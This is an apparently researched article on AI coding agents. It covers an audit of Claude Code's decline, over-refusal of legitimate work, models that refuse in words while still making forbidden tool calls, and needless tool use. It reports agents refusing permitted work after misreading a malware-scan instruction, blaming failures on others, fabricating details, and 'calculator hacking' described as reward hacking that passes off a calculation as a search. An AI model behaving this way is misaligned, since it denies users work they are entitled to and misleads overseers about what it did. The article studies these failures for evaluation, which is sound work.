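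The users' accounts would also conflict. The first group would date the trouble to early March and the second to the end of the month. The third would have noticed nothing until mid-April, and might have suspected the others of using the tool badly. No single cause fits all three accounts. An analyst can see the separate changes only by splitting the sessions by effort setting, idle time and software version.

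Anthropic has not published the real shares or the size of each effect, so nobody outside the company can draw the actual curve.

### An outside audit of 6,852 sessions

The most detailed evidence from users came before the postmortem. On 2 April, Stella Laurenzo, senior director of AI at the chip company AMD (PC Gamer, *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*), filed a fault report, issue 42796, on Claude Code's public GitHub page. According to TechRadar, she wrote that Claude could not "be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks" and that every senior engineer on her team had similar experiences.

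Her collaborator Ben Vanik (2026) published the full analysis in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*. It covers 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls, from 30 January to 1 April. Vanik had been using many copies of Claude Code at once to write low-level software, such as drivers for graphics chips.

The main measure is reads per edit, the number of times the agent opened a file divided by the number of times it changed one. In the earliest sessions, Claude typically read the target file, related files and tests, and searched the project for other uses of the code before editing. Later it often read only the target file, or edited without reading.

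| | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to a file the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Visible self-corrections per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

As examples of the harm, Vanik reports that Claude inserted new code between a comment and the function it described, duplicated logic already in the file, and broke naming rules in its instructions.

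Reads per edit is a useful measure because a short program can calculate it from ordinary logs, without an answer key or an LLM judge. But no single value is correct, so the ratio is meaningful only when compared with a baseline from similar work. A low ratio may mean that the agent already had the files in its context, and a high one may mean that it wasted calls by opening every file before a small edit.

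### What the stop hook counted

Vanik also used a hook to count how often Claude tried to stop too early. Anthropic's documentation defines a hook as a command, web request or prompt that runs automatically at a set point in a session. A "Stop" hook runs once per turn, when the agent is about to finish. It receives details of the event and can return a decision, such as refusing to let the agent stop.

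Vanik's stop hook was a short script that searched Claude's last message for several dozen phrases, such as "should I continue" and "good stopping point". If it found one, it blocked the stop and sent Claude a correction as its next instruction. It did this at most once per turn, which prevented an endless loop.

The script fired 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March, about ten times a day, and Vanik reports no violations before that date. The largest category, with 73 cases, was "ownership dodging", in which Claude attributed a failure to something other than its own changes. Another 40 were requests for permission to continue, which are a mild form of over-refusal when the user has already authorised the work.

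The jump from zero to ten a day is weaker evidence than it looks, because Vanik wrote the script in response to these incidents and it may not have been running in February. He does not describe searching the older logs for the same phrases, which would have shown whether they appeared before then. The figures are also inconsistent, since the categories add up to 149 and the daily counts to 176, but the stated total is 173.

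The script also doesn't check whether Claude was right. The phrase "existing bug" triggers it even if the bug existed before Claude touched the code. Claude then receives an instruction that nothing is pre-existing and that it must investigate and fix the failure. This would sometimes stop Claude from making an excuse, but it would also sometimes push Claude to take the blame for a fault it had correctly reported.

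### Anthropic's reply

Vanik had noticed that the text of Claude's reasoning disappeared from his logs between 5 and 12 March, and connected this with the decline. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied on 6 April and also posted his reply on Hacker News. He said that Anthropic had only hidden the reasoning from the interface and that the model still reasoned as before. The transcripts stored on a user's computer no longer contained the text, so a model that analysed them could mistake hidden reasoning for missing reasoning.

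An outside check supports his account of the logs. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening stored sessions and finding a 600-character signature where the reasoning should have been. According to the documentation McCanna cites, the signature contains the encrypted reasoning, and only Anthropic has the key.

Vanik also estimated how much Claude was reasoning from the length of each reasoning block's signature. In 7,146 blocks that still had both the signature and the text, their lengths were closely related (a correlation of 0.971, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship). The estimated median length of reasoning fell from about 2,200 characters in the period up to 8 February to about 720 in late February, and was about 600 after 12 March. Most of the fall came before Anthropic began hiding any reasoning text, so the hidden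 text cannot explain it.

Cherny pointed to two other changes to explain that earlier fall. One was the medium effort setting. He dated it to 3 March, a day before the date given in the postmortem, but that is still too late to explain a decline in February. The other was adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how long to reason on each turn. It became the default with Opus 4.6 on 9 February, which fits Vanik's estimates well.

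Vanik disagreed. He wrote on Hacker News, as "noxa", that he had been using maximum effort with adaptive thinking switched off, and that he suspected Anthropic of rationing reasoning according to server load. VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* reports that Laurenzo also said no combination of effort settings had stopped Claude Code from quitting early or taking the easiest path. It also reports that Cherny, when asked whether he knew of any internal change that could have caused the decline, said there was none. The caching bug was active when he first replied on 6 April, but Anthropic took more than a week to find it, so he may not have known about it.

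### Fabrications on turns without reasoning

Later in the Hacker News discussion, Cherny said he had checked five transcripts from another user against Anthropic's records. Effort was set to high on every request, but Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it made up details. These included a version number for the payment service Stripe, part of the identifier of a saved code change, and a list of software packages. The turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny thought adaptive thinking was giving some turns too little reasoning, and said his team was investigating.

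This is a valuable clue about one cause of confident confabulation, because it links individual fabrications to a recorded lack of reasoning in the same turn. But all five transcripts came from one dissatisfied user, and Cherny did not report how many turns without reasoning were correct. If Claude skipped reasoning on hundreds of simple turns and got nearly all of them right, a lack of reasoning would be a poor predictor of fabrication.

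He suggested turning off adaptive thinking. One person said this made a huge difference, but the user who had sent the transcripts tried it and soon reported further poor results, including another invented answer. The postmortem does not list adaptive thinking among the three causes it identifies.

### How far the audit can be trusted

The audit is good evidence that Vanik's sessions changed, but much weaker evidence of why. The logs appear to come from one engineer whose work was unusual. Laurenzo's colleagues had similar impressions, but the data doesn't include their sessions.

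The baseline also contains relatively few edits. Vanik's percentages imply about 1,160 between 30 January and 12 February, compared with roughly 14,400 and 14,900 in the two later periods. The ratio varied widely within the baseline, from 21.8 reads per edit in the first, incomplete week to 6.3 in the next. Anthropic only released Opus 4.6 in February, so at least the first two days of data must have come from an earlier model. Part of the apparent decline in Opus 4.6 may therefore reflect the change of model.

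Vanik's work changed as well. In February he ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of one project. In early March he expanded to five to ten or more sessions across ten projects. A change in the mix of work can lower the ratio of reads to edits without any change in the agent. For example, if unfamiliar code needs ten reads per edit and routine work needs two, the overall ratio is 6 when half the edits are routine and 2.8 when 90% are. Vanik could have tested this with separate ratios for each project, but he gives only the combined figure.

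Vanik also had Claude Opus 4.6, the model he suspected, analyse the logs and write the report. This is a bigger problem for the interpretation than for simple counts, which anyone with the files could repeat. For example, the report gives 5 p.m. Pacific time as the hour with the least reasoning, with a median of 423 characters, but its table shows lower medians for 7 p.m. (373) and 9 p.m. (411). The report also ends with Claude pleading for its ability to think to be restored. Claude could observe its past reasoning only through the same logs, so the plea adds no evidence.

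Some of the early records may be missing. The percentages imply about 16,400 tool calls by 12 February, but the cost table lists fewer than 1,600 requests to the model for January and February combined, which would mean more than ten tool calls per request. Vanik says Claude had deleted many of his January logs and marks that month's data as incomplete, but he gives no such warning for February. The report's claim that requests rose 80-fold from February to March is therefore doubtful, even before allowing for the extra projects.

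The biggest problem with using the postmortem to explain the audit is that most of the measured decline came before any of Anthropic's three changes. Reads per edit had already fallen to 3.2 in the week of 23 February, about three-quarters of the way from 6.6 to 2.0, and Anthropic made the first change on 4 March. That change did not affect Vanik's main sessions if he had already set his effort to maximum. The caching bug began only a week before his logs ended, and the length limit came two weeks after they ended. InfoQ (2026) correctly finds that the symptoms match closely, while noting that the postmortem does not verify every claim in the audit.

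That leaves adaptive thinking, the change of model, the different mix of work and the gaps in the logs as possible explanations for the February decline. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, concluded from the postmortem that the harness had caused the problems, not the models. Two people on Hacker News reported the same bad habits from Claude in other companies' harnesses, which would be hard to explain if Claude Code's harness were the only cause. Someone could test this by running the same tasks on all four combinations of the January and March versions of the model and harness. Neither Anthropic nor Vanik reports having done so.

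## When agents refuse legitimate work

In the spring of 2026, some programmers found that Claude agents would read their code, decide it was harmless, and then refuse to edit it. Hacker News' *Regression* begins with a complaint from a user of Claude Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic supplies the harness. Whenever the agent read a file, the harness added an instruction to check the file for malware. The agent found none, but it took the instruction to mean that it must not write or change any code, and it quit. The user still had to pay for each of these sessions.

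The instruction was presumably meant to stop Claude from improving malicious code, but Claude applied it to all code. When another programmer in the thread told Claude in one sentence that the code was not malware, Claude agreed and stopped scanning those files.

The model may have contributed too. Bolt, a service that builds apps from written descriptions, warned customers that Opus 4.7 sometimes commented on whether ordinary code was "malicious" or "benign" and might then pause or fail to finish the task. Bolt called this a formatting issue and suggested switching to Opus 4.6 or Sonnet until it had a fix. That advice suggests the older models worked better in the same product.

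According to claudekit's *Claude Code 2.1.117* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's release notes, an update on 22 April stopped false malware warnings in subagents (agents that the main agent starts to do part of a task) when they ran a different model from the main agent. Claudekit does not connect this fix with the refusals. In a later version, Anthropic fixed a similar false alarm, in which harmless messages from the harness triggered warnings about prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material the agent reads).

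These reports are good evidence that a safety instruction in the harness can make an agent refuse ordinary work. None of them gives a refusal rate, so they don't show how common the problem was.

### How training, filters and context add refusals

Post-training also teaches models to decline harmful requests. Models generalise from the examples they see, and may learn to react to words and topics common in harmful requests. An administrator's request to delete accounts or collect passwords for a security review then looks much like an attacker's.

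Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTBOUNDARY*, gave agents tasks that looked risky but that the user had authority to request. The open model Qwen3.8-27B completed 37.1% of them, while a variant called "Uncensored" completed 90.2%. The two share a name and a size, so the standard version could probably have done most of the tasks it failed. However, the uncensored variant was much worse at avoiding unauthorised actions, handling 66.4% of disguised harmful tasks safely, compared with 97.4% for the standard version.

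A safety classifier is a separate program, often a smaller language model, that screens requests or actions and blocks those it scores as too dangerous. It can add refusals without any change to the agent's model. Because harmful requests are rare, most of the requests that even an accurate classifier blocks can be legitimate. Suppose 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful, and the classifier blocks 95% of these and 1% of the legitimate ones. It then blocks 95 harmful requests and 999 legitimate ones, so 91% of its blocks are mistakes. If the operator makes it stricter, so that it blocks 99% of harmful requests and 3% of legitimate ones, it blocks four more harmful requests and 1,998 more legitimate ones.

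Context can have the same effect, as the malware instruction did. An agent's own history may also matter, because the agent may treat an earlier refusal or warning as a precedent. In a March 2026 research note, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, described a possible case in which the behaviour of its agent, Orbert, changed after repeated adversarial safety tests. This was a single uncontrolled observation, so something other than the tests may have caused the change. A better experiment would start with two copies of an agent, put only one through the safety tests, and then give both the same ordinary work. If the tested copy refused more often, the experimenters could clear its history and see whether the difference disappeared.

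### A small chance at every step

A chatbot that needlessly refuses 1% of requests is a minor nuisance, but an agent with the same fault at every step is much less useful. If the chance of a needless refusal at each step is p, and one refusal ends the task, the chance that a task of n steps stops early is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 20-step task with p = 1%, this is about 18%.

| Chance of needless refusal per step | Tasks stopped in 20 steps | Tasks stopped in 100 steps |
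| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% |
| 1% | 18% | 63% |
| 2% | 33% | 87% |

The formula assumes that steps are independent, but refusals probably cluster in certain tasks. If 1% of tasks provoked a refusal at every step and the rest never did, the rate per step would still be 1%, but only 1% of tasks would stop. If no task contained more than one refusal, 20% would stop. An operator therefore cannot work out how many tasks will stop from the per-step rate alone, and has to count stopped tasks directly.

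The malware instruction was a particularly bad case because it came with every file, so an agent that read 20 files before editing anything had 20 chances to misread it.

Some refusals do less harm than the formula predicts, because a user who is watching can answer a question or tell the agent to continue. If nobody is watching, an agent that stops at midnight to ask about something its instructions already allow may leave the whole night's work undone.

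### Testing requests that only look dangerous

Researchers first measured over-refusal in chat. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) reviews two of the main tests. XSTest (2024) looks for what its developers call exaggerated safety, where a model refuses a clearly safe prompt because it resembles an unsafe one. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. OR-Bench (2025) has many more safe prompts that safety-trained models are likely to refuse, and its results show a trade-off between rejecting toxic requests and answering innocent ones.

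Both tests grade a single reply, but it may not be clear whether a request is acceptable until an agent has started work. The agent might have to look up who owns a file, whether a manager has approved a payment, or where an export will go. A failed task is also harder to interpret, because the agent may have refused, made a mistake or lacked the ability to do it.

Yang and colleagues write four versions of each task, all built around the same tools and workflow. They start with an openly harmful task, then write a version that looks routine but still requires a forbidden action. The other two are harmless, though one looks risky. In an invented example about a customer database, the openly harmful version might ask the agent to steal card details. The disguised version would call the export of those details a backup and send it to an unapproved address. The ordinary version would back up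 the product list, and the risky-looking one would export card records to a secure store for an authorised fraud investigation.

The benchmark has 1,000 of these families, or 4,000 tasks. A language model simulates the tools, and the agent sees only the request, the tools and the state of the simulated system. Automatic judges then read the whole trajectory and the final state. One judge scores whether the agent handled the task correctly, and another scores whether its actions were safe. Both use a scale from 0 to 3, with a pass mark of 2.

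Yang and colleagues tested 17 combinations of model and harness. These are some of the results:

| System | Risky-looking authorised tasks completed | Routine-looking unauthorised tasks handled safely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 28.1% | 98.9% |
| GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw | 36.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.9% | 83.6% |
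| DeepSeek V4 Pro in DeepSeek's harness | 45.6% | 94.3% |

Not every incomplete task is an over-refusal. SmolLM3-3B, a very small model, completed only 4.6% of the risky-looking tasks, but it scored 2.6% across all four versions, so it could hardly do any of the tasks. The benchmark's strict definition of over-refusal requires evidence that the agent stopped, stalled or avoided a necessary action when it could still have finished safely. The completion rates in the table are not based on that definition.

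For Claude Opus 4.8, though, the published averages rule out lack of ability as the main explanation. It averaged 80.3% for correct handling across all four versions. Even if it handled every harmful and disguised task correctly, it must have completed at least about 81% of the ordinary harmless tasks to reach that average, assuming nearly all its runs received a valid score. Its completion rate therefore fell by at least 40 percentage points when harmless work looked risky. The same calculation for GPT-5.5 gives a minimum of only 35% on ordinary tasks, so its 28.7% is weaker evidence of over-refusal than it first appears.

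The harness also made a difference. GPT-5.5's completion rate on the risky-looking tasks was 8.5 points higher in OpenClaw than in Codex, with slightly better safety. Yang and colleagues link this to OpenClaw's instructions, which push the agent to keep using its tools until it finishes. With DeepSeek's harness, DeepSeek V4 Pro's completion rate fell by 10.3 points and its safety score rose by 10.7.

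Yang and colleagues also trained a small module that revises the agent's reasoning just before each action, using what the agent has learned during the task. It raised completion of the risky-looking tasks in all ten systems, by an average of 18.2 points. Average safety on the disguised tasks rose by 5.4 points, although it fell in two systems. Better use of the available evidence can evidently reduce both kinds of error.

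These rates are not estimates for ordinary use, because the tasks were designed to confuse agents. The scoring is also uncertain. Human and automatic scores for correct handling were within one point of each other in 91.0% of comparisons, but on a scale of 0 to 3, one point can turn a pass into a fail. The benchmark is more useful for comparing agents, including versions of the same agent. An operator could run the same task families after each update and check whether results had changed more on authorised tasks that look risky than on ordinary ones.

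### Over-refusal in longer conversations

*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in conversations that average 14.7 turns. A simulated user adapts to the agent's replies and may have honest or harmful aims. Permission can also change during the conversation, for example when an approval expires or the user asks the agent to send a report to somebody outside the company.

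Each trajectory receives one of five labels: safe completion, correct refusal, unsafe completion, over-refusal or indeterminate. Runs in which a tool or the environment failed are labelled indeterminate, so that a broken tool does not count as a refusal. Over-refusal includes both outright refusals and unnecessary restrictions that seriously impair the work. The labels are based on recorded actions and the policy in force at the time. LLM judges assess questions of interpretation, and humans review uncertain cases.

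The benchmark contains 35 scenarios and more than 2,500 trajectories. Among 13 models, over-refusal rates ranged from 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 33% for Mistral Large 3, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 17% and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 30%. If needless refusals were equally likely on every turn and independent across turns, the lowest and highest rates would correspond to about 0.5% and 2.7% per turn over 14.7 turns.

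In this test, the models that wrongly refused more often also tended to comply with unsafe requests more often. Across all 13 models, the published rates of over-refusal and unsafe completion have a correlation of 0.94. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest rate of unsafe completion, at 2%, and Mistral Large 3 had the highest, at 58%.

This is compatible with the trade-off in the DeepSeek and Qwen results. Those comparisons kept the model the same, or nearly so, and varied how cautious it was. Asif and colleagues compared different models, some of which are better at telling permitted actions from forbidden ones. The earlier table shows the same difference between Kimi K3 and GPT-5.5, which have identical safety scores but very different completion rates. If an update makes an agent refuse more, its operator should not assume that it has become safer.

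Asif and colleagues call their results preliminary, and the broad ranking in their table is more credible than any single figure. For Llama-3.3-70B, the table lists a 97% completion rate on benign tasks and a 10% over-refusal rate. These add up to 107%, so they cannot be shares of the same set of tasks.

### Refusing in words but acting anyway

The easiest way to count refusals is to search an agent's replies for phrases such as "I can't help with that". This search can miss an agent that stalls without openly refusing, and it can count a refusal when the agent has already performed the action.

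In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) measured how well a model's refusals in chat predict what it does with tools. They wrote 2,304 prompts in finance, healthcare, education and law. Half were harmful and half benign, and each request came in three forms: plain chat, with tools available, and with tools and added pressure. Short programs checked every tool call against 20 forbidden actions, such as retrieving protected data or leaving out a required approval.

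The researchers then took only the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat and counted how often the same model made a forbidden tool call when it was given tools and the matching request.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Of those, forbidden call with tools under normal prompting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 22.9% |
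| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3% | 13.2% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% |

There were 384 harmful requests in each form, so Qwen3-14B refused about 289 in chat and then made a forbidden tool call on about 150 of the matching requests. In a chat test, it would have seemed almost as cautious as Llama-3.1-70B, but it was more than twice as likely as Llama-3.1-70B to act on a request it had refused.

Command R 7B has the lowest figure partly because it seldom used tools. It called a tool on 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were forbidden. On benign requests it used a tool 40% of the time, compared with 83% for Llama-3.1-70B. An agent can look safe on harmful requests because it rarely uses tools for any request, so a test also needs to include legitimate ones.

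Only the tool versions of the prompts name specific tools, so some of the difference from the chat versions may come from the wording rather than the presence of tools. All five models are also open, and several are small, so the percentages may not apply to the strongest agents.

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, had earlier found a more direct contradiction in six larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Within a single run, a model would call a forbidden tool and then refuse in its final reply. One model said it had to follow data protection rules after calling tools to look up clinical data and export a document with forbidden settings. Half of the prompts named the tools and half gave only the goal. All six models contradicted themselves in this way, and 219 cases occurred even when the system prompt told the model to check that each action was authorised.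 Cartagena and Teixeira detected refusals by matching phrases, so they may have misread some of the 219 replies, but they checked the tool calls with programs.

To look for a cause, Gupta and colleagues also compared each model's internal activity on harmful and benign chat prompts, and found a pattern associated with refusal. In four of the five models, the pattern was weaker when tools were available, and in all five a weaker pattern predicted forbidden calls. Restoring it to its chat level prevented between 13% and 90% of those calls, depending on the model, mostly because the model then called no tool at all. When the researchers strengthened the pattern enough to remove nearly all forbidden calls, the models also stopped using tools for benign requests or wrote worse answers. Stronger safety training could plausibly cause over-refusal in the same way, although the experiment altered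 finished models and did not retrain them.

### When an agent should stop

Some increases in refusals are improvements. An agent that once deleted customer records on a vague instruction and now asks first will have a higher refusal rate and do better work.

How cautious an agent should be depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let q be the chance that the user does not want an action, L the loss if the agent takes it anyway, and c the cost of a needless pause. Acting has an expected cost of qL and stopping has an expected cost of (1 − q)c, so the agent should stop when q is greater than c/(L + c). Suppose a needless pause costs £10. If an unwanted deletion would cost £990, the agent should stop when q is above 1%. If the agent could undo the deletion for £10, it should stop only when q is above 50%.

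The same agent should stop more often when it has access to payments or live databases, so a baseline has to match tasks by stakes as well as by subject.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that agents currently don't stop often enough. They blame "compliance bias", meaning incentives to go ahead without the necessary information, evidence or authority. Human raters prefer confident, completed answers, and most benchmarks give an agent the same credit for guessing a record number correctly as for checking it. Some web benchmarks give an agent zero for abstaining, the same score as for leaking a user's credit card details. They also cite the ToolEmu test, in which even the safest agent failed 23.9% of the time. Failures included inventing missing inputs and going ahead despite ambiguous instructions. In a case from Microsoft's security testers, an agent asked to "get rid of" one record deleted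 the whole database table.

However, agents can pass some benchmark tasks without acting. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian also cite an audit in which an agent that returned empty replies scored 38% on τ-bench, more than GPT-4o. An agent that refused everything could presumably pass many of the same tasks, so the pass rate may partly hide growing over-refusal.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian want agents to pause for a specific reason and then try to resolve it. They describe three situations:

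- The agent lacks information that the tool requires. If a manager says "give Sarah a bonus", the agent should ask which Sarah, how much and why.
- The agent cannot confirm something it depends on, such as whether an earlier payment went through. It should make one limited check, then continue or hand the task to a person.
- The next step would create a commitment or a serious change that nobody has clearly approved. The agent should explain the consequences and ask for approval.

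The malware refusals fail this standard. The agent had already answered its specific question, whether the code was malicious, and should then have continued.

Under the proposal, software checks these conditions before each tool call, instead of leaving the decision to the model's general level of caution. In a preliminary evaluation with 144 scenarios and seven model families, the software blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions, but the agents remained usable in only 75% to 92% of authorised scenarios. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian found that operators could adjust the balance between blocking hazardous actions and allowing legitimate work.

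Their system also records why the agent stopped, what it did next and the outcome. When refusals increase, a reviewer can use those records to check whether the agent really lacked the approval or information it reported as missing.

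## When agents call tools they do not need

When OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT began, in some conversations, to use its web browser as a calculator and then behave as if it had done a search. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI call this "calculator hacking" in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They know of no other significant new kind of misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations across the GPT-5 series.

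The calculation may be right, but the call still misleads the user, who believes the answer came from a web page. A test that checks only the answer would miss the problem. Williams and colleagues classify the habit as reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn reward in training without doing what the designers wanted. Rewarding any use of the browser could cause this, since typing in a sum would earn as much as a real search.

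An LLM judge labelled samples of real conversations and found this habit in 11.0 of every 100,000 GPT-5.2 replies and 35.2 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, about three times as many. The researchers had forecast a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4 by having it reply to conversations that users had started with GPT-5.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between the test and live environments. The same method would have revealed the habit in GPT-5.1 before release, so it can find a new kind of bad call even when its forecast of the rate is wrong.

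### What makes a call needless

A tool call is needless if the agent would have got the same result without it. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes redundant calls, which fetch something the model could have worked out or remembered, from irrelevant calls, which use a tool that cannot help. Irrelevant calls are easy to test for. When none of the available tools suited the question, leading models called one 19.8% of the time on average, and open models 37.5%.

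Redundant calls are harder to define because models differ in what they can do without tools. A researcher can give each question one label for all models, marking whether it needs a tool. These labels take little effort and stay the same across model versions, but they only suit clear cases. Multiplying two three-digit numbers is not a clear case, because a large model may do it reliably while a small one needs a calculator.

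Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, decide separately for each model whether a question needs a tool. They ask the model the question ten times without tools and label the tool unnecessary only if all ten answers are right. This rule is strict and somewhat noisy. A model that gets a question right 95% of the time has only a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of getting ten right in a row, so repeating the test could easily change the label. The rule also doesn't check whether the tool would have helped.

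In *SMART*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) define the overuse rate as the share of all questions on which a model calls a tool even though it can answer without one. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the rate was 66.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and 30.3% for Mistral-7B.

Mistral's overuse rate is low partly because it is worse at maths, so the two models' habits differ less than these rates suggest. Without tools, Llama solved 82.3% of the problems and Mistral 50.6%, which implies that Llama called a tool on about 80% of the problems it could already solve and Mistral on about 60%.

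The same effect can look like drift. Suppose an agent can answer 60% of questions unaided and calls a tool on half of those, for an overuse rate of 30%. If an update raises the share it can answer to 80%, the overuse rate rises to 40%, even though the agent still calls a tool on half the questions it could answer unaided. Anyone comparing versions should therefore track β separately, or count calls on a fixed set of questions that every version can answer unaided.

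### How a reward for correct answers produces extra calls

Companies often train models to use tools through reinforcement learning in which a program checks the final answer. If the reward depends only on that answer, the model receives no penalty for making unnecessary calls.

Suppose a model answers a certain kind of question correctly 95% of the time from memory and 95.5% of the time with a search. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.95 without the search and 0.955 with it. Training therefore favours the search, although it improves the outcome of only one question in 200. If a penalty λ is subtracted from the reward for every call, the average reward with the search falls to 0.955 − λ, and training favours answering from memory once λ is greater than 0.005.

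Zeng and colleagues give the general condition. If R is the reward for a correct answer, a call increases the expected reward only when it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than λ/R. When λ is zero, any improvement is enough. A call that makes no difference then leaves the reward unchanged, so training may not remove the habit of making such calls.

To test this explanation, Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models to solve maths problems with a Python interpreter. When the reward depended only on correctness, the 7-billion-parameter model went from 2.2 to 6.8 rounds of tool calls per problem. Some of the extra calls may have been useful, because the model also became much more accurate over the whole of its training. The researchers then continued training with a penalty of 0.05 per call on correct answers. The table compares the two versions of this model on GSM8K and on two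 years of AIME, a much harder maths competition.

| Test | Calls per problem, correctness only | Calls per problem, with penalty | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, with penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 2.2 | 0.3 | 92.3% | 92.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 40.0% | 35.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 8.6 | 2.5 | 23.3% | 24.2% |

On average, tool calls fell by two-thirds and accuracy by 1.1 percentage points. Accuracy fell further on AIME 2024, but that set has only 30 problems, so the loss amounts to little more than one problem. A 32-billion-parameter model made 60.7% fewer calls with slightly higher average accuracy. Changing the reward removed most of the calls and barely affected the answers, which is good evidence that the reward matters. However, the evidence covers only one kind of task and one kind of tool, and results may differ with search engines or company databases.

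The penalty for tool calls was stronger than it looks. In this experiment, a correct answer earned 1 without a call and 0.95 after one call, while a wrong answer earned −1. A model that is right with probability p therefore averages 2p − 1 without a call. If one call changes that probability to p′, the average becomes 1.95p′ − 1. For a problem the model solves 95% of the time, a call improves the average only if it raises the success rate above 97.4%, so the half-point gain from the search would not be enough. Yet a correct answer after the maximum of 16 calls still earned 0.2, far more than a wrong answer.

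### Whether models can tell what they can do alone

A model might also call tools because it underestimates its ability to answer without them. Zeng and colleagues had models answer each question 1,024 times without tools, then compared the share of correct answers with the number of calls the same model made when it had tools. The number of calls stayed roughly level as unaided accuracy rose, whereas it should fall if models judged their own ability well. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls per question even on questions it got right more than 90% of the time unaided, and it often made no call on questions it got right less than 20% of the time.

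The researchers then trained two models on pairs of solutions to the same problem, so that each became more likely to produce the solution with fewer calls. Calls fell by 82.8% for ReTool-32B, which had already been trained to use tools, but by only 22.7% for Qwen3-8B. Accuracy rose slightly in both. Because the training favoured solutions with fewer calls, it would probably have reduced them whatever the cause, so the drop does not show that misjudgement caused the calls.

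### Asking an agent to use tools less

The obvious remedy is to instruct agents to call tools only when they need them. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested several such instructions in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, using the When2Tool benchmark. Its tasks cover calculation, factual knowledge and multi-step procedures in 18 simulated settings. Models can mostly do the easy tasks, such as working out what a one-line program prints, without tools. The hard tasks nearly always need a tool, and some are about invented events that no model could know.

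Without guidance, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. The table shows how different instructions changed the results, averaged over six Qwen and Llama models. The last row shows a different method, in which a classifier decides whether the agent needs a tool.

| Method | Calls per easy task | Accuracy on easy tasks (points) | Calls per hard task | Accuracy on hard tasks (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
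| "Only if necessary" | −0.09 | −0.3 | −0.04 | −1.9 |
| "Expensive, use sparingly" | −0.55 | −6.3 | −0.35 | −11.1 |
| "Do not use any tools" | −0.72 | −18.1 | −0.69 | −41.4 |
| Classifier | −0.66 | −1.1 | −0.24 | −0.8 |

Asking the models to call tools only when necessary changed almost nothing. Asking them to use tools sparingly reduced calls, but it also removed calls that hard tasks needed. Llama-3.3-70B was an exception, making fewer calls under this instruction while gaining accuracy on easy and medium tasks and losing almost none on hard ones. A stronger model may follow such an instruction more sensibly, but an operator would have to test that.

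Sun and colleagues also told models to reason, before acting, about whether they needed a tool. This helped some models on easy tasks, but Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% because the model generated text about intending to call a tool and then never produced a valid call.

Instructions about tools can also go out of date when the model changes. Anthropic has warned developers that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to the system prompt than earlier models. An emphatic instruction to use a tool, written because an older model used it too rarely, may make these models use it too often. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* also lists differences between Claude Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 in when they search at low effort and how they group tool calls. An operator who changes models but keeps the old prompt may therefore see more tool calls or fewer.

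### Reading the need for a tool from inside the model

The classifier in the table uses the model's hidden states, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. For each task, Sun and colleagues recorded these numbers just before the model began its reply. They also had the model attempt the task without tools to see whether it needed one. They then trained the classifier on 900 tasks to predict from the hidden states whether the model needed a tool. The classifier is linear, which means it multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

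The classifier scored an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 on 2,250 new tasks, depending on the model. AUROC is the chance that a classifier gives a higher score to a random task that needs a tool than to a random task that does not, so guessing would score 0.5. The classifier still scored at least 0.83 within each difficulty level, so it was not just separating easy tasks from hard ones.

The software uses the prediction to choose the first sentence of the model's reply, which states either that the model can solve the task directly or that it needs a tool. The model then continues from there. This removed 38% of calls and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. On a separate search benchmark, it removed up to 56% of calls with no loss of accuracy. But the method requires access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a closed model through an API cannot use it.

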